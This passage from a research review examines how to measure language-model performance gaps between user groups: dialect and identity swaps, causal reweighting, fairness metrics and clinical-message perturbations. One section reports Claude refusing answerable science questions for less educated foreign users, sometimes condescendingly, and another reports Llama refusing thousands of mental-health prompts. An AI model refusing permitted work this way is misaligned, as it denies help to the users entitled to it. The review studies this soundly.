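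LLM judges' verdicts vary by language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models on five tasks in 25 languages. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, to measure how consistent each judge's verdicts were across languages. The average was about 0.3, and results were particularly poor in languages with little training text. Larger models were not reliably more consistent.

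More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a study in which agreement between GPT-4o and people depended heavily on the question. Kappa was 0.42 for whether a text assumed someone's gender but 0.03 for the text's overall quality. Agreement was also weaker in some low-resource languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that evaluators need to validate the judge and its instructions separately for each language.

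### Why the best possible predictor can score differently

Even with large samples and perfect marking, a gap between groups may remain because the best achievable performance differs between them. Pfohl and colleagues explain how such differences arise. They study models that predict a yes-or-no outcome *Y*, such as whether a patient has a disease, from some information *X*, where *A* is the patient's group.

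Their argument uses causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. In some diagrams *X* influences *Y*, as when smoking causes disease, and in the others *Y* influences *X*, as when disease causes symptoms. A double-headed arrow links group membership, *A*, to *X* or *Y* through something unrecorded that differs between groups, such as exposure to pollution. They do not treat group membership itself as a cause. The four simplest diagrams are below, with medical examples.

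| Diagram | Direction | What differs between groups | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *X* → *Y* | The mix of *X* | One group smokes more, but smokers in both have the same risk |
| Outcome shift | *X* → *Y* | The chance of *Y* for a given *X* | Both groups smoke equally, but pollution adds to one group's risk |
| Label shift | *Y* → *X* | How common *Y* is | The disease is more common in one group but has the same symptoms |
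| Presentation shift | *Y* → *X* | The pattern of *X* for a given *Y* | The disease is equally common but has different symptoms |

Two "complex" diagrams combine the differences within each direction. Here, "shifts" means differences between groups at one time, whereas in earlier sections it meant differences between training and use.

The best possible predictor outputs the true probability of *Y* given *X*, or given both *X* and *A*. Pfohl and colleagues found that using it does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of these six settings. For example, suppose the best guess from a medical test is right 95% of the time when the result is clear and 60% of the time when it is unclear. These rates are the same for everyone, but 90% of group A's results are clear and only 50% of group B's. The best predictor is then right 91.5% of the time for A and 77.5% for B. Improving the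 predictor cannot close this 14-point gap, though a better test might.

#### Comparing like with like

To see whether a difference in the mix of cases explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation. The evaluator chooses a control variable *V*, such as whether the test result was clear. Each person in the whole population then gets a weight proportional to the probability that someone with their value of *V* belongs to group *a*. This gives the population the same mix of *V* as the group. The evaluator calculates

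*T*ᵃ = (performance in group *a*) − (weighted performance in the whole population).

In the example, reweighting the population to match B's half-and-half mix gives 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5%, which is B's score. *T* is therefore zero, and the difference in mix explains the whole gap.

If the model gets only 50% of B's unclear cases right but still gets 60% of A's, B's score falls to 72.5%. If the groups are the same size, the weighted population scores 73.3%, so *T* is only −0.8 points, because most of the population's unclear cases are B's. Weighting group A alone to B's mix would show the full 5-point difference, but each of A's few unclear cases would then count nine times as much as a clear one. Pfohl and colleagues warn that such weights can make estimates unstable, which is why they compare each group with the whole population.

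The right control variable depends on the diagram. For a model that does not use group membership, *V* = *X* explains the gap under covariate shift, and *V* = *Y* explains it under label shift. Neither is generally enough in the other four settings. If the model is the best possible one for each group, controlling for its risk score always explains the gap, because a score of 30% then corresponds to a 30% chance of disease in every group. A nonzero *T* with the score as control is therefore evidence that the same score corresponds to different chances of disease in different groups.

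*T* can be zero even when the model is worse than it could be. If a model got 50% of unclear cases right in both groups, when a better one could have got 60%, controlling for clarity would still explain the entire gap. B would get most of the avoidable errors, because it has most of the unclear cases. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish between a group having harder cases and the model being a poor fit for the cases that group tends to have.

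If group B mostly writes in a dialect that a language model handles badly, controlling for dialect will seem to explain B's low score, even though the model needs to improve on that dialect. When the text almost always reveals the writer's group, hardly anyone outside B writes similar text to compare with B's. Pfohl and colleagues show that controlling for *X* is then enough to explain any gap, whatever caused it. An evaluator should control only for differences that would justify a lower score.

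Pfohl and colleagues checked their theory on simulated data, with 50,000 examples to train each model and 20,000 to test it, and the results generally matched. They then tested it on Californian census records from 2013 to 2018. For predicting whether someone earned over $50,000, controlling for the recorded information explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups. It generally did not when the task was to predict whether someone had public health insurance, and there, telling the model people's race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. The census data were tables of facts about people, so the results support the method for prediction tasks more than for chatbots.

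#### What selection bias does

All of this assumes that the data represent the people who will use the model. Pfohl and colleagues add a variable *S* to the diagrams to indicate whether a person is in the data. If selection depends only on *X* or only on *A*, the best predictor for each group in the selected data is also the best for that group in the full population. If selection depends only on *Y*, the predicted risks will be wrong, but a given score will still correspond to the same actual risk in every group. If it depends on *Y* together with *X* or *A*, the same score can also correspond to different actual risks in different groups.

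One simulation keeps 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with it in the first group and 25% in the second. Among people whose true risk is 50%, the risk in the remaining data appears to be 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model trained on these data will underestimate risk in both groups, more so in the second. Tests on data selected the same way will not reveal the error, because people with the outcome are underrepresented there too.

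Pfohl and colleagues recommend using weighted evaluation alongside ordinary subgroup scores and stating the causal assumptions behind it. If selection bias is a concern, a random sample of the intended users is better than any correction. Kawano and colleagues also recommend a random sample, because one cannot tell from the labelled data alone whether a correction is right.

### Changing only the identity

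An identity-swap test gives the model the same case twice and changes only the person's identity, so the comparison isn't affected by differences between the groups' cases. However, any change of wording can alter a language model's answer, so a different answer may not be due to the change of identity. The next section covers swaps in dialect and clinical text.

Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, shows how this can mislead. Five models explained a fixed decision, such as rejecting a job applicant, in 400 pairs of prompts that differed only in a cue such as the person's name. Veldanda measured the absolute difference between the two explanations in length, tone and six other respects, and found all eight differences "significant", with *p*-values below 10⁻⁶².

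But an absolute difference can't be negative, so its average will be above zero whenever the explanations vary in length. If the lengths for any two names varied independently with a standard deviation of 20 words, the average absolute difference would be about 23 words, even with no difference between groups. The study's average was 30 words. The study didn't compare pairs of names from the same group, so we can't tell how much of the 30 is ordinary variation.

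Signed differences are more informative because random variation tends to cancel out. Veldanda reports 25 of them, of which four were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about one. Explanations for women averaged 17 words longer than those for men, and explanations for Muslims gave fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians. These results are much weaker than the *p*-values suggest, but they do at least measure differences between groups.

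A placebo control measures the ordinary variation directly by making a change that should not matter. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used one in ComFair, a benchmark of 479,066 items that add further identities to existing fairness tests. For example, "a man and a woman" becomes "an Asian man and an Asian woman", while the question and the correct answer stay the same in substance. In a multiple-choice task, they inserted "White", "Black" or the placebo word "standing" in the same position and measured the change in F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false alarms and misses.

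| Model | "White" | "Black" | "Standing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (chat) | +0.065 | +0.174 | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | +0.034 | +0.118 | −0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.016 | +0.201 | −0.036 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.011 | +0.016 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.002 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Average | +0.025 | +0.102 | −0.008 |

For three of the models, "Black" had a far larger effect than the placebo, so inserting a word does not by itself explain the effect. "Black" barely changed the scores of the two Qwen models, and for GPT-5-mini the placebo changed the score more than "White" did. A single placebo word also shows little about how much the effects of harmless words vary, so a stronger test would use several.

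The scores rose when the text mentioned Black people, which is evidence that the models react to race, but not that they serve Black people worse. Zhang and colleagues also found that averages hid changes in both directions. When they added "Black" to items about gender in a task where models had to recognise biased text, GPT-5-mini's average score rose, with 52% of its previously wrong answers becoming right and 17% of its previously correct answers becoming wrong.

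Randomness in the model's answers adds further noise. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked six models the same 448 questions 20 times each. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 gave its most common answer to a question 99.5% of the time, but Llama 3 did so only 73% of the time. Asking a model like Llama 3 the same questions again would change many of its answers, so a swap test needs repeated runs of both versions.

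### Weighting by harm

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) combines results from many tests into a single score that gives more weight to serious harms. It sorts nine uses of language models into three tiers. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health get a weight of 3; education, recommendation and translation get 2; and news summaries and general chatbots get 1. Each of 12 datasets yields a fairness score from 0 to 1, and the HALF score is the weighted average of these scores, multiplied by 100.

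The weights are a moral judgement, and Mekky and colleagues invite users to change them. Translating a patient's consent form, for instance, would belong in the top tier. They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 and reported that the weights changed the ranking substantially. GPT-4.1 came second with an unweighted score of 60.3 but scored 47.5 with the weights. But the plain average of its 12 published dataset scores is 48.6, so the weights account for only about one point of the fall. By the same calculation for all eight models, the weights only swap two pairs of neighbours in the ranking.

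How HALF measures fairness within each dataset matters more. In one dataset, models classified cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the fairness score depended on differences in performance between groups. Llama 3B scored 0.78 for fairness and GPT-4.1 only 0.33. Yet when cases were grouped by defendant state, GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 53.8 out of 100 for its worst-served group, compared with 12.3 for Llama 3B's. Llama 3B had small gaps because it did badly for every group. A score based on gaps between groups rewards equally poor performance, just as it would reward levelling down, and weighting the score by harm doesn't fix this.

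HALF also counts refusals as unfairness in some tests. Llama 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts in a mental-health dataset, particularly when the person was a minor, and its empty answers lowered its fairness score to 0.20. Refusing to help one age group is a real difference in service, but it needs a different remedy than wrong answers do. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), an identity-swap test of eleven models in English and Mandarin, instead reports refusals separately from its bias scores.

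### Intersectional groups

A model can treat women and men equally on average, and Black and White people equally on average, and still treat Black women badly. Tests of such intersectional groups have small samples, and some fairness measures work poorly on small samples.

Boufaied and colleagues used two parts of BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about short scenes involving two people. One part combines race with gender and the other combines race with social class. Some scenes do not contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". The main measure, differential fairness, compares how often each group gets a given outcome, such as an answer that goes against the stereotype. It is the smallest ε for which

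(rate in one group) / (rate in another group) ≤ *e*^ε

for every pair of groups and every outcome. Equal rates give ε = 0. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.11 on the race and class questions that had enough information, which means that one group's rate was about three times another's.

If one group's rate is zero and another's is not, the ratio has no upper limit and ε is infinite. This happened in 13 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and question type. It is especially likely when the outcome is rare. Suppose the true rate is 5% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 20 questions. Each group has a 36% chance of a count of zero, so at least one almost certainly will have one, and the measure would then show unlimited unfairness even though the true rates are equal.

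A more accurate model can even have a worse ε than a less accurate one. On race and gender questions that gave too little information to answer, GPT-4o correctly chose "unknown" almost every time, but its few other answers fell unevenly across groups, so its ε was infinite. Llama 3 was right only 24% of the time, but it guessed so often that every group had some favourable answers, and its ε was just 0.53.

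The study's other group measure has the opposite weakness, in that it can understate large gaps for small groups. It takes the difference between a group's rate and the overall rate, multiplies it by the group's share of the data, and reports the largest result. A group that makes up 2% of the data and has a rate 50 percentage points below the overall rate would score only 0.01. In all 24 combinations, this measure was between 0.00 and 0.03.

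Adding a small constant to every count keeps differential fairness finite, but the choice of constant can then determine the result. If one group gets 0 favourable answers out of 20 and another gets 2 out of 20, adding 1 to each group's favourable and unfavourable counts makes the second rate 3 times the first, whereas adding 0.1 makes it 21 times. Publishing the counts with their uncertainty is more informative. A count of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, and the difference between these two groups comes from only two answers.

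## What happens when only the wording or the stated user changes

A researcher can keep a question's meaning the same and change only its wording or the description of the user, as in an identity-swap test. The main weakness of these tests is that a language model or a set of rules usually generates the altered version. If the rewriting changes the meaning or produces text that nobody would send, a fall in accuracy is poor evidence of how the model performs for real users.

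### Stated user traits

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short first-person biography before each multiple-choice question, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered them in four runs, with each biography and without one. A refusal to pick an option counted against accuracy.

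In one experiment, pairs of biographies had the same hobbies and other details and differed only in education:

| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 77.4% | 74.1% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
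| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 80.4% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 48.4% | 45.7% | 50.1% |

Low education lowered Claude's SciQ score by 2.4 points when the user was American and by 25.5 points when the user was Iranian. Being Iranian made almost no difference if the user was educated, so testing either trait alone would have missed most of the drop. GPT-4's score stayed within two points of its control score throughout.

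Llama 3 scored 21 points lower on SciQ when a biography described the user as a highly educated American than when there was no biography, and it scored higher on TruthfulQA with every biography than with none. Comparing a biography with no biography therefore mixes the effect of the trait with the effect of adding a paragraph about hobbies. Comparing two biographies is safer, but the result can still depend on how they are written. In a second experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted real biographies of PhD students, and Llama 3 scored about 90% on SciQ for the educated Americans. They report no systematic difference between real and generated biographies, but for this model and group the difference was more than 20 points.

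Claude's low scores for less educated Iranians recurred with other biographies, though the loss was smaller. Its SciQ accuracy was about 80% for two more Iranians, 83% to 85% for two Chinese users and 92% for two Americans, all with little education. GPT-4 lost two to three points with all six biographies, including the American ones. The direction of Claude's result is therefore fairly secure, but its size is not. Asking a thousand questions gives a precise score for one biography, but one or two biographies are too small a sample to give a precise score for a group.

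Some of the loss came from refusals. Claude declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these foreign users less than 2% of the time. Across the five less educated Iranian and Chinese biographies with published scores, Claude's accuracy averaged about 11 points below its accuracy with no biography, so the extra refusals may explain more than half of the loss. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude avoided subjects such as nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks.

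Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude's refusals and judged 43.7% of those to less educated users condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% of those to educated users. An earlier version of the paper (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) quotes a refusal in which Claude said the terms seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to preference training, which may reward a model for withholding an answer that could mislead someone, but they did not test this.

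Few people start a chatbot conversation with a paragraph about their schooling. The closest real case is a chatbot with a memory feature, which stores facts about the user and uses them in later conversations. The generated biographies are also probably caricatures, because GPT-4 was asked to describe someone "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English". All three models date from 2024, so the results don't measure how current models treat such users.

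### Less fluent English

A newer test changes the user's English instead of describing it. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, started with real requests in Chinese for writing help, such as editing a text or drafting a message. A language model translated each request into English at set levels, from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent), on five scales from a rubric for learners' essays: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. 34 open-weight models answered the same 5,000 translations, and another model graded the answers out of five.

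Each extra level on a scale went with an improvement of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the answer, so the difference between the bottom and top of one scale would be roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points. The models mostly did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but weak organisation and vocabulary in the request tended to reappear. That matters for someone who uses a chatbot precisely because they can't write a polished letter in English.

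Some of this effect may not come from fluency. The "content" scale measures how relevant and well developed the ideas are, so a request at level 1 may give the model less useful information. The grader also saw a good translation of the original request, so it would have marked a model down for missing a detail that the poor translation had lost. People who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, so some may have lost details. The grader was only moderately reliable, with a correlation of 0.55 between its scores and people's.

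Zhou, Lin and Jurgens don't claim to reproduce everything that learners write, and native speakers of Arabic or Spanish will make different mistakes from Chinese speakers. Their results are good evidence that many recent open-weight models give somewhat worse help when the prompt's English is worse, but weaker evidence of how much worse the help is for real learners.

### Dialect

African American English has its own grammar and is spoken mainly by Black Americans. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 2,850 questions in this dialect. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.5% in science and mathematics, from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science, and from 80.4% to 68.7% in the humanities. The other six models also lost accuracy in every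 subject area. The losses were smaller on 1,333 logic puzzles, where GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 62.0%.

When Zhou, Wan and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo the same 100 questions ten times each, its answers also varied more for the dialect versions, and its average accuracy was 76% instead of 88%. Its explanations used simpler language too, which could be helpful or patronising, depending on whether the reader wanted it.

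Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, found much smaller losses. They used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules to standard English, to convert three question sets into six varieties of English. GPT-4o-mini's score on the African American English versions fell by 2.3 points on MMLU, 0.7 on SciQ and 1.9 on BoolQ, a set of questions from Google users.

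Pan and colleagues also report much larger losses, of up to about 20 points, by counting only the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. The choice of questions makes a big difference, as these changes in MMLU accuracy show:

| Model and variety | All rewritten questions | Only those answered correctly in standard English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, African American English | −2.3 | −7.7 |
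| GPT-4o-mini, Chicano English | −6.1 | −4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Singaporean English | −2.8 | −11.2 |
| Gemma 2B, Singaporean English | 0.0 | −21.6 |

The last column cannot show an improvement, because it includes only questions the model originally answered correctly. Any change of wording will turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and this measure counts only the first kind. Gemma 2B scored 34.1% in both standard and Singaporean English, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Many of its correct answers were probably luck, and the rewording changed which questions it got right. Its loss of 21.6 points therefore shows unstable answers, not worse service for Singaporeans. GPT-4o-mini's answers also changed in both directions in African American English, where it lost correct answers on about 5.5% of all questions and gained them on about 3.2%.

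The scores in the first column also cover different sets of questions. The standard English score covers 11,672 questions, but the Chicano English score covers only the 6,772 that the program changed, which may have been harder to begin with. The last column compares scores on the same questions, and there Chicano English has the smallest loss of the six varieties.

Pan and colleagues also applied the grammatical rules one at a time. Three had large effects: using "it" in place of "there" ("it's a problem with the car"), leaving out forms of "to be", and using "y'all". Each alone produced at least 45% of the loss from the whole dialect, among questions that a rule could change and that the model had answered correctly in standard English. Several dialects share these features, so training on a few constructions might help speakers of more than one.

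#### Is automatic rewriting faithful?

The two dialect studies overlap enough for a rough comparison. Mistral 7B lost between 3.8 and 6.4 points in the three MMLU subject areas when a language model did the rewriting, but only 1.8 points when Multi-VALUE did. The rewriting method is an obvious possible cause of the difference, but the studies also used different prompts and samples of questions, which may explain part of it.

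Zhou, Wan and colleagues checked their rewriting in two ways. Native speakers rated converted sentences 7.97 out of 10 for realism, slightly above the 7.62 for an earlier converter. However, their main comparison of converters used 100 sentences written by GPT-4, and exam questions may be harder to convert. The researchers also converted questions back into standard English and report 93.7% equivalence in meaning. If this means that 6.3% of the questions had changed in meaning, and GPT-4 Turbo got all of those wrong as a result, the changes would explain up to 6.3 points of its 10.7-point overall loss on MMLU. Converting back is also an imperfect check, because the second conversion can repair a mistake or add one.

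Multi-VALUE makes different errors. Its rules come from a database of spoken English, and to stress-test models it applies rare rules more often than speakers do, which might exaggerate the loss. But Pan and colleagues cite a study in which models did worse on text people wrote in African American English than on Multi-VALUE's version, which suggests that the program misses some of what makes real dialect hard. Neither method replaces asking speakers to write the questions themselves. The evidence that these models did worse on dialect wording is good, but estimates of the loss range from a couple of points to more than ten.

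### Patient messages

In medicine, a change of wording could affect whether someone sees a doctor. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 6,232 versions of clinical cases and had ten physicians assess 2,454 of them. For each version, they asked whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether to arrange a test, referral or other resource. The correct answer was the majority vote of three physicians who had read the original case.

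GPT-4o rewrote the cases in four ways. One version swapped the patient's gender and another removed it, after the researchers had excluded cases where gender might matter medically. The other two made the tone slightly more colourful or slightly more uncertain, as in "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". No physician saw two versions of the same case.

GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original cases, and the physicians on 90.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy was 10.1 points lower on the versions with a colourful tone. That figure compares different sets of cases, because only two of the four sources, Reddit posts and messages from cancer patients, had versions with altered tone. Within each of those two sources, the drop was nearly the same, at 10.1 points for the Reddit posts and 10.3 for the cancer messages.

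The physicians lost about 5 points on each of these two sources. Part of this loss comes from the scoring, because the physicians who read an original had helped set the correct answer by voting on it, which raised their scores. Those who read the altered version had no such advantage.

A colourful rewrite might also change what the text implies about the patient's condition, making different advice reasonable. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions. The table shows the change in accuracy in points, averaged over the four kinds of rewrite. The paper's summary gives DeepSeek-R1-32B's drop in accuracy on whether the patient should come in as 12.5 points, but the detailed results average 22.5, so the table uses 22.5.

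| | Accuracy on originals | Manage at home | Come in | Test or referral | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −0.7 | −22.5 | −19.5 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |

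For colourful tone alone, GPT-4o's average loss on these cases was about 5.4 points, roughly half the original figure. So the models changed their advice in cases where the physicians' majority did not. But the researchers selected these cases because the physicians' majority stayed the same, so the +0.8 for physicians is not evidence that physicians are steadier. If they had instead kept the cases where GPT-4o's advice stayed the same, GPT-4o would have looked perfectly steady. Before the selection, the physicians' majority differed between versions in roughly 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the rewrite. Some of those differences were probably just disagreement between one set of three physicians and another.

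The study also lacks a control for the rewriting itself, such as a rewrite that leaves both gender and tone unchanged. On whether the patient should come in, DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 82.8% on the originals and between 59.0% and 61.8% on every kind of rewrite. Swapping a patient's gender, removing it, adding "really" and adding "maybe" all lowered the score by about the same amount, so the drops probably have a common cause, perhaps GPT-4o's rewriting itself.

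When patients sounded less certain, models sometimes recommended more care and sometimes less. After a patient with stomach pain wrote more tentatively about the symptoms and a spicy lunch, all five models switched to recommending a test or other resource that the physicians thought unnecessary. Another patient had found swallowing painful for a week. The uncertain version of that message changed little more than "difficulty" to "some difficulty" and "a side effect" to "likely a side effect", but four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or a test, both of which the physicians wanted.

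#### What the studies found for women

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier set of four models, including GPT-4. MIT News lists typos, extra whitespace and colourful language among the changes that could reduce accuracy. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that altered messages made the models 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage their condition at home. MIT IMES's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that the changes altered advice more often for female patients, and that a higher percentage of women were told not to seek care when doctors thought they should.

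The models in the 2026 study tended to make the opposite error, recommending more care than the physicians did, and rewriting often increased this tendency. The studies used different models, prompts and rewriting, so it isn't safe to assume that models will generally tell emotional patients to stay at home.

It also found less evidence of a disadvantage for women. Most differences between female and male patients were too small to distinguish from chance. The main exception was MedGemma-27B, which was 8.5 points less accurate for female patients on whether they should come in. Gourabathina and colleagues describe this as a consistent disadvantage because the gap was still 5.5 points after the gender swap. But they grouped patients by their original gender, so after the swap the "female" cases described men. The gap should have reversed if the model had been reacting to the stated gender.

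Suppose the original gap (−8.5 points) is the difference in difficulty between the two sets of cases plus the effect of stating "female", and the gap after the swap (−5.5 points) is the same difference minus that effect. Then the difference in difficulty is (−8.5 − 5.5)/2 = −7 points, and the effect of the stated gender is (−8.5 + 5.5)/2 = −1.5 points. Each gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, so an effect of 1.5 points could easily be chance.

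#### People are sensitive to presentation too

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared four models with 36 medical students on 800 versions of clinical cases. They concluded that the models were more sensitive than people to changes in gender and style. The students were more sensitive to changes in format. They recommended fewer resources and more self-management when they read a conversation or summary that a language model had produced from the case. Using a model only to summarise notes could therefore still change doctors' decisions.

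The conclusion about gender and style is less secure because it relies on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other. *MedPerturb* treats a high value as a sign of stability. But the models almost never recommended self-management, and mutual information is close to zero whenever nearly all cases get the same answer. A model that answers "no" to the same 99% of cases in both versions scores only 0.06, even though none of its answers change, while a person who answers "yes" to half the cases and changes one answer in ten scores 0.37. Counting how often each model or person changed an answer would be a fairer test.

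### When sensitivity to tone becomes a gap between groups

These results about tone imply a performance gap between groups only if some groups write colourful messages more often than others, or if such messages reduce the model's accuracy more for some groups. If everyone is equally likely to write a colourful message and it reduces accuracy by the same amount for every patient, the model is unreliable but no group is affected more than another.

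Let *p*ᵍ be the share of group *g*'s messages that have the tone, and *L*ᵍ the accuracy that the group loses on those messages. Tone then adds

*p*ᴮ*L*ᴮ − *p*ᴬ*L*ᴬ

to group B's disadvantage. Take GPT-4o's loss of 5.4 points under colourful tone. If 40% of B's messages and 10% of A's were colourful, the gap would grow by 0.3 × 5.4 = 1.6 points.

*Sense and Sensitivity* cites research linking such language to underrepresented patients and to worse care, but it doesn't measure how often any group writes this way, which we would need to know to tell whether the effect differs between groups. The tone tested would also have to match the tone patients use, and a few extra uses of "really" may be a poor imitation of how an anxious patient writes.

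The gap can also grow when the shares are equal, if the same change harms one group more. The 2025 result for women suggests this, since the researchers altered messages from both sexes and the advice to women changed more. That result doesn't depend on women writing differently from men.

Dialect tests come closer to measuring a group gap, because a dialect belongs to a group by definition. But some speakers may switch to standard English when they type to a chatbot, and a 10-point drop on dialect questions would lower overall performance by only 2 points for someone who writes a fifth of their messages in dialect. Biography tests apply only if the model has this information about the user, either because the user gave it or because the chatbot stored it.

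### Remedies at the time of use

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change its instructions, rewrite the user's message or combine several answers. Zhou, Wan and colleagues tried the first of these on MMLU questions in African American English. GPT-4 Turbo's results were:

| Added instruction | Standard English | African American English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 71.8% | 10.7 |
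| Answer as an expert teacher | 83.8% | 75.9% | 7.9 |
| Consider the cultural context | 81.9% | 74.5% | 7.4 |
| Recognise the dialect | 81.7% | 74.8% | 6.9 |
| Explain readably | 82.3% | 72.4% | 9.9 |
| Several of these combined | 83.6% | 78.8% | 4.8 |

The combined instructions more than halved the gap while raising both groups' scores. GPT-3.5's gap also fell, from 6.8 points to 2.9. Adding a few lines of instructions takes less effort than any other remedy here. But the cultural instruction can include the user's race, which the developer may not know. Stating it could also backfire, since Haq and Saldías found that models refused Black users more often when the prompt stated their identity.

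Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, had Llama-2-13B rephrase questions in the supposed styles of White and Black men and women, then gave the rephrased questions to small reasoning models. One test was to predict from census data whether someone earned over $50,000. Accuracy was 60% for the "Black female" phrasing and 70% to 75% for the others.

Voting over several paraphrases reduced the largest difference between two groups' answers from 0.16 to about 0.09, on a scale where zero means identical distributions of answers. On open-ended prompts, removing signs of identity reduced the largest difference from 0.28 to 0.22 on a different measure. The share of consistent predictions across four clusters of paraphrases rose from 74.1% to 93.8%.

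The imitation of group styles was crude. One "Black female" version began "Hey girl" and used the word "edumacation". It also included Llama's apology for being unable to write stereotypes, which the second model received as part of the question. A wrong answer to that prompt is very weak evidence of how well the model answers Black women. The neutral version of the open-ended test is also easier than real use, because the researchers told the paraphrasing model to imitate "another person" instead of a Black woman, whereas a deployed system would have to neutralise a message the user had already written.

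Zhong and colleagues do not report accuracy after either remedy, so the answers could have become more alike without becoming more correct. Voting can also widen a gap in accuracy. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time in A's wording and 40% of the time in B's, and its errors are independent. A majority vote over five answers is then right 84% of the time for A but only 32% for B. Voting helps B only if the paraphrases avoid the wording that caused the errors.

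They also don't report how much extra computation or time this takes. Writing five paraphrases and answering each could take ten calls to a model instead of one, with a longer wait if the calls run one after another. Voting also needs answers that a program can count, so it works better for "yes" or "no" answers than for a page of advice.

Neutral rewriting can also remove meaning. In African American English, "he be coughing" means he coughs regularly, so changing it to "he is coughing" loses something a doctor would want to know. Pan and colleagues cite research in which a substantial gap remained even when a model was asked to translate dialect into standard English first. One possible reason is that the model doing the rewriting may itself misread the dialect.

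## Whether fairness survives a change in the user population

Rewording tests compare two versions of the same question. In ordinary use, people also start asking different questions, and a model that performed equally well for two groups on test data can then perform worse for one of them.

Suppose a model answers 95% of short prompts correctly and 70% of long ones, whoever sends them. Groups A and B both send 80% short prompts, so both get 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90% accuracy. Then B's users start giving the model tasks with longer prompts, such as summarising documents, so only 40% of their prompts are short.

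| | Short prompts (A / B) | Accuracy (A / B) | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 80% / 80% | 90% / 90% | 0 |
| Only B changes | 80% / 40% | 90% / 80% | 10 points |
| Both groups change | 40% / 40% | 80% / 80% | 0 |

The model has not changed and is still equally accurate for both groups on prompts of the same length. B's accuracy falls by 10 points because its users now send more long prompts, on which the model is less accurate. The gap is always 25 points times the difference between the groups' shares of short prompts, so it could reach 25 points if A sent only short prompts and B only long ones. If the model were equally accurate on short and long prompts, no change in prompt length could create a gap.

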